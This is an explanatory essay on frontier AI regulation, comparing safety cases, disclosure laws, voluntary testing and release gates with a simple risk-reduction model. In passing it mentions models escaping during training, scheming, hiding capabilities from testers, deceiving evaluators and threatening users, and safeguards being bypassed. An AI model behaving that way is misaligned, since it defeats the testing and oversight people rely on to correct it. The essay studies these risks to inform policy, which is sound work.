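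A safety case begun at release cannot prevent an agent from escaping during training. Starting earlier would require a developer to consider, for example, whether a new training method might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. It would also create a record of that decision before the company had spent most of the money.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. In one template, researchers cite test evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but they don't argue why that evidence is enough. The model might instead have scored low because the testers used weak tools or did not give it enough time. Spelling out the argument would help a regulator notice this possibility.

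Developers have not agreed on which hazards a safety case must cover. One influential proposal covers only disasters that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. But a model that pursues the wrong goal can cause little damage at first, and engineers would want to record that hazard before it became a catastrophe. AI developers have no equivalent of the international standard that car makers can use to decide how much protection a hazard requires.

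British safety law often requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A company can stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test is difficult to apply if a failure could kill everyone. Engineers usually combine the probability of an event with its severity, and if they treat the severity as infinite, even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk. Every safeguard would then seem worth its cost, and engineers could not use the calculation to choose between them, so someone must still decide what probability is acceptable.

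Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are useful at all. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who worries that writing safety cases encourages poor reasoning and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod safety case is a reason to take Greenblatt's concern seriously, because the people who wrote it had a list of hazards and still argued towards the conclusion they expected.

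Feakins and colleagues want to improve AI safety cases. They sketch one for deceptive models and weapons-related abilities, with controls during development, at release and afterwards. As an example of reducing a risk, they cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut scheming, or covert pursuit of unintended goals, from more than 10% to less than 1% in tests. The developer would then have to document the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. The operator of a British oil platform must also convince the regulator before work begins. California, Illinois and the European Union do not require developers to get a safety case approved before releasing a model.

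## Which catastrophic risks each approach reaches

Frontier AI developers face several catastrophic risks with little in common, whereas the operator of an oil platform can build its safety case around a few well-understood dangers, such as a gas leak that catches fire. A rule that works well against one AI risk may do nothing about another. For example, testers can measure how hard it is to get a model to help with a nerve agent, but their results won't show whether the company cut other tests short because a competitor was about to launch.

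| Risk | What compliance checks can find | What testing and research can find | What neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Whether the developer set a threshold and applied the safeguards it promised | Whether the model gives useful help, and how long an expert needs to defeat its safeguards | How many people would try, and whether they could build the weapon |
| Cyberattack | Whether the developer limits access and monitors use as promised | Which attacks the model can complete on a practice network | Whether defenders will fix their own systems in time |
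| Loss of control | Whether monitoring and containment were in place | How often the model exceeds its authority in test situations | How it behaves in situations nobody has set up, or when it hides what it would do |
| Internal use before release | What the developer reports to officials in confidence | How the model behaves during training, if testers get access that early | What happens at a company that tells nobody |
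| Openly released model weights | Whether the developer assessed the risk before release | What the model can do, and whether further training removes its safeguards | Who has copies and how they have changed them |
| Developers below the legal thresholds | Almost nothing | The abilities of any model that testers can download or buy access to | Models that small developers keep private |
| Competitive pressure to move fast | Weaker promises, skipped steps and shorter tests | Very little | What the company would have done without competitors |
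| Dangers nobody has yet thought to test | Only what an employee happens to report | Some surprises, mainly from open-ended research | The rest, until they cause harm |

### Where the approaches differ most

Testing has its clearest advantage over document review on biological and chemical misuse. When AISI compared two models, one model's safeguards took about 40 times longer to defeat than the other's. An inspector who had only the documents might have found a full set of safeguards for both models and no sign of this difference.

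Compliance rules currently cover more of the risk from developers' internal use of models before release than safety research does. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of this risk, while AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect dangerous properties to emerge mainly during training, when they are hardest to assess. A company's summary can contain only what the company chose to measure, so the law would cover more of this risk if it also gave outside testers access during training.

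Ball and Ramakrishnan also explain how a threshold based on computing power can leave out a dangerous model. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but OpenAI almost certainly trained it with fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that California's SB 1047 would have used as its threshold. Models like these also do better when they get more time to reason about a question, and a threshold based on training doesn't count the computing power used for that. A company could also use a large model to discover a training method that needs less computing power, then train a powerful successor below the threshold.

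One proposal would regulate companies according to their total spending on AI research or computing power. The rules could apply to everything a large developer does, including its small models and internal work. They wouldn't cover a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. If that company sold access to the model or published its weights, public testers could examine it whether or not the company met a legal threshold.

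For open-weight models, the timing of a test matters most. A bad result before release can lead the developer to keep the weights private, but after release, defenders can only use it as a warning.

Documents show more about competitive pressure than tests do. For example, outsiders could compare published versions of a company's framework to see whether it has weakened its commitments, although this wouldn't relieve the pressure to weaken them. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company had hoped its original policy would start a "race to the top", in which competitors would introduce similar policies and improve their safeguards. But competition later led Anthropic to drop its own promise to pause.

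### Dangers missing from the checklist

OpenAI had not planned to test whether hundreds of its agents would cooperate in an attack, and American policymakers had also paid little attention to that danger. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to classify 684 proposed and enacted federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026.

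| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that describe clear measures against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1 |

These figures measure how much attention a risk gets and are little evidence of protection against it. A minor bill counts as much as a major law, and the study leaves out general laws, such as those against hacking, that may also apply. Still, a regulator who turned these documents into a checklist would probably have left out cooperation between agents. A standard set of tests can also leave out risks that get little attention.

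### A simple model of risk reduction

A regime reduces a risk only if it succeeds at four steps in a row, and each step has a probability of success.

- *Coverage* (*C*) is the share of the total risk that comes from the developers, models and stages of work to which the regime applies.
- *Detection* (*D*) is the chance that the regime reveals a danger it covers.
- *Action* (*A*) is the chance that a revealed danger changes a decision.
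- *Effect* (*E*) is the share of the danger that the changed decision removes.

The regime may also add some risk of its own, *R*, for example through an accident during a test. The share of the original risk that it removes is then:

*C* × *D* × *A* × *E* − *R*

The three examples below use invented numbers and leave out the added risk for now. They all set *E* to 0.5, because even a developer that withholds a dangerous model may release it later, have it stolen, or see a competitor release a similar one.

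| Invented example | Coverage | Detection | Action | Effect | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.7% |
| Voluntary testing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5.4% |
| Testing with a release gate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 24.3% |

Voluntary testing removes twice as much risk as disclosure because it detects three times as many dangers, which more than makes up for its lower coverage. The release gate removes 4.5 times as much as voluntary testing even though its tests are no better. A factor of 3 comes from acting on bad results more often, and a factor of 1.5 comes from covering companies that would not have volunteered.

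Because the factors multiply, a very low value for any one of them makes the product very low too. A perfect test that never changes a decision doesn't reduce risk, and neither does a strict requirement applied to the wrong models.

### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

Changing one number at a time shows how far each assumption would have to move before two regimes tied.

| Changed assumption | New result | Now level with |
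|---|---|---|
| Disclosure detects 40% of dangers instead of 20% | 5.4% | Voluntary testing |
| Voluntary testing detects 30% instead of 60% | 2.7% | Disclosure |
| The gate changes 20% of decisions instead of 90% | 5.4% | Voluntary testing |
| The gate covers 10% of the risk instead of 90% | 2.7% | Disclosure |

Disclosure could reach 40% if companies had to report near misses and officials had the skill to investigate them. Detection by testing could fall to 30% if models hide what they can do. Suppose testers find 90% of the dangers a model shows but only 10% of those it hides, and the hidden ones make up three-quarters of the risk. Average detection is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, or 30%.

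A gate might change only 20% of decisions if officials granted exceptions whenever a company complained about a delay. Its coverage could fall to 10% if it applied only at release and most of the danger arose earlier. The Hugging Face attack showed that danger before release is a realistic worry for loss of control.

Added risk matters most for the weaker regimes. If accidents during testing added 3% to the original risk, voluntary testing would reduce total risk by only 2.4%, slightly less than disclosure would. If they added more than 5.4%, voluntary testing would increase total risk. With the same 3% added, the gate would still reduce total risk by 21.3%.

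The model treats the four factors as independent, but a real gate might lower detection by giving companies a reason to choose easy tests. If the gate's detection were halved to 0.3, it would remove about 12% and still rank first. The model also leaves out what a government learns from one regime that could help it design the next, and much of the case for disclosure laws depends on that learning.

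### Should rules wait for evidence?

Nobody knows the real values of these factors, and some researchers think governments should find out more before they pass strict laws. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), written during the debate over SB 1047, argues that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence about the risks, because a major law based on a misunderstanding of its target may do more harm than good.

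They want researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds compared with existing technology such as search engines. By this measure, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards added little danger if weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic found.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence can prevent it from appearing. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

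Their case rests partly on biases in the existing evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and according to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure, and disasters that haven't happened leave no data. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth. By the formula for event-free years, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28% per mission.

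Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for process rules. One is to make developers register frontier models even if they never release them, so that the rules cover more internal use. Another would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. They argue that lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court, so a company may prefer to keep no record if it has the choice. A duty to document dangers removes that choice and, if outsiders can read the record, gives the company a reason to address the dangers.

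The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also support transparency requirements, suggest a registry of capable models, and want tests that give early warning of danger. The groups disagree mainly about how much can safely wait until the evidence improves. Transformer noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe and opposed SB 1047. Casper and colleagues add that five of *A Path*'s 17 authors had industry affiliations that the paper didn't list. Readers should know about those affiliations, but they don't make the paper's argument wrong.

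The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) makes the simplest case for process rules, which is that even if current tests were worthless, governments should still require analysis and reports so that they can write better rules later. It also points out that a first disaster can be predictable. Geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt in 1980 after more than a century of quiet. But correct warnings are easy to find afterwards, and a fair assessment of such predictions would also count the confident warnings that turned out to be wrong.

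Experience since then only partly supports process rules. SB 53 helped outsiders scrutinise OpenAI's framework, but the best evidence about the Hugging Face attack and about safeguards came through voluntary access. A duty to report produces useful evidence only if it covers the right facts and someone qualified examines them.

Casper and colleagues' list of process rules also includes independent risk assessments and public AI institutes, so it covers safety research as well as compliance. Some of these duties have more serious downsides than others, because registering a model mostly adds paperwork, while a required test can itself be dangerous.

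The evidence of cyber risk is much stronger than it was in 2024. OpenAI's experts have watched GPT-6 Astra break into a widely used browser, and AI agents have attacked a real company. It would be hard to argue that there is still too little evidence of danger to support a release gate for such abilities, although officials would need to show that their test and threshold were sensible. The evidence on biological weapons and lasting loss of control is less direct, so a threshold for those risks is harder to choose.

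A conditional rule can be adopted before that evidence arrives. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the "if-then commitments" proposed by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the first safety frameworks. Under these commitments, a developer must have certain safeguards in place if its model has a certain capability. People can agree on the rule even if they disagree about when the capability will arrive. Bommasani and colleagues want a similar blueprint that matches policies to conditions. A law would be harder to abandon than a voluntary commitment, which a company can withdraw.

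### Weak rules as preparation for stronger ones

Some people who want a ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe still support modest laws like SB 53. They don't expect a published framework to stop a misaligned model, and a sufficiently capable model might also deceive its testers. But they hope such laws will identify the main developers, protect whistleblowers and reveal alarming behaviour while governments can still respond.

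In the invented examples, disclosure removes 2.7% of the risk and a release gate removes 24.3%, a difference of 21.6 percentage points. If a disclosure law raised the chance of a later gate by 12.5 points, the expected benefit would be 0.125 × 21.6, or 2.7 points, equal to the law's direct effect. But the law might also make legislators feel they had already dealt with the problem. If it lowered the chance of a gate by 12.5 points, the loss would cancel the law's direct effect.

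AI laws have grown stronger in some ways, such as Illinois's audits, but the newer state laws have not revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. American drug law took 56 years to become much stricter. In both cases, it is hard to tell whether the first law led to the later ones or growing public concern led to them all.

Supporting a weak law has little downside if no stronger bill is competing with it. The decision to support it is harder when campaigners must choose where to direct a year's work, or when a weak federal law would override stronger state ones.

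### Time away from safety work

Another objection is that compliance takes safety researchers away from research. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, cite an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. The share could be much higher for a safety team, because its members know the most about what the reports must contain. There is little direct evidence from frontier developers either way.

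If paperwork took a fifth of the testers' time and detection fell by the same proportion, from 0.6 to 0.48, the release gate in the invented example would remove 19.4% of the risk instead of 24.3%. That loss is small compared with the gate's benefit. A disclosure law has a much smaller benefit, so the same burden could outweigh it.

Casper and colleagues answer that most of the duties they propose are light, and that leading companies have already promised to meet many of the more demanding ones. But if a company already does what the law requires, the law adds little burden and changes little about what the company does, except to make stopping harder.

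A strict rule might bring more people into safety work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says he wanted the first frameworks to be "forcing functions". A company that could not train its next model without better safeguards would have a strong reason to develop them quickly. This incentive depends on the rule being able to stop the model, because a company that only has to file a report can hire someone to write it without improving its safeguards.

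### When a clean report makes people careless

False assurance, like that from the Nimrod's safety case, could do more harm than lost time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned in February that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks were still limited and that no standardised audits existed. Customers and officials who trust a framework may therefore be relying on unchecked promises.

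In the invented example, the disclosure law covers 90% of the risk but fails to detect 80% of that, so 72% of the total risk is covered but undetected. If a clean report led people to take fewer precautions, and this raised the undetected risk by 5%, the law would add 3.6% to the total risk. Since it would remove only 2.7%, it would slightly increase the risk overall.

The release gate leaves 36% of the total risk covered but undetected, so the same 5% increase would add only 1.8% to the total. Government approval might reassure people more than a company's own report, but even if it raised this undetected risk by 50%, the gate would still reduce the total by about 6%.

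Regulators can limit false assurance by requiring reports to state what testers did not examine. That disclosure helps only if readers act on it, for instance by restricting what an agent can access even after it passes its tests.

### Will AI make compliance cheap?

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that the cost of AI regulation will fall because they expect future AI systems to do much of the work, such as writing transparency reports, following changes in the law, answering regulators' questions and watching for incidents. Some burdens would remain. If a law made developers wait six months before publishing a model's weights, automation could not shorten the wait.

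Using AI to write compliance reports weakens the objection about staff time and makes it easier for small companies to comply, so legislators could extend coverage to more developers. But it doesn't improve the detection of danger, because writing a report faster doesn't make a weak test reveal more.

Automation could improve detection if it made the tests themselves better. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect AI systems to test other models' safeguards by attacking them and to help researchers understand how models make decisions. AISI already has an automated technique for finding jailbreaks. The effect on a regime's effectiveness depends on whether automated testers find dangers that human testers miss and whether companies can manipulate them. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that a company could mislead an automated compliance system into approving its conduct.

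They also propose an *automatability trigger*, which would delay a rule until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law against exporting models that make it much easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect only once the government found an automated test that cost at most $10,000 per model and misclassified at most 1% of dangerous models and at most 1% of safe ones. They acknowledge that dangerous models might be developed before such a test exists.

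The accuracy requirement could cause a longer delay than the proposal suggests. To show with 95% confidence that the test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would need to run it on about 300 models they already knew to be dangerous and miss none. There may not be that many before the law is needed. The proposal leaves the decision to officials' reasonable discretion, so they could accept weaker proof, but they would then know less about how many dangerous models the test would miss.

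O'Keefe and Frazier note that someone could also use the scores from a cheap and accurate test to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens. A government that built such a test would have to control access to it, even though the trigger in their example requires the test to be available to every company the law covers.
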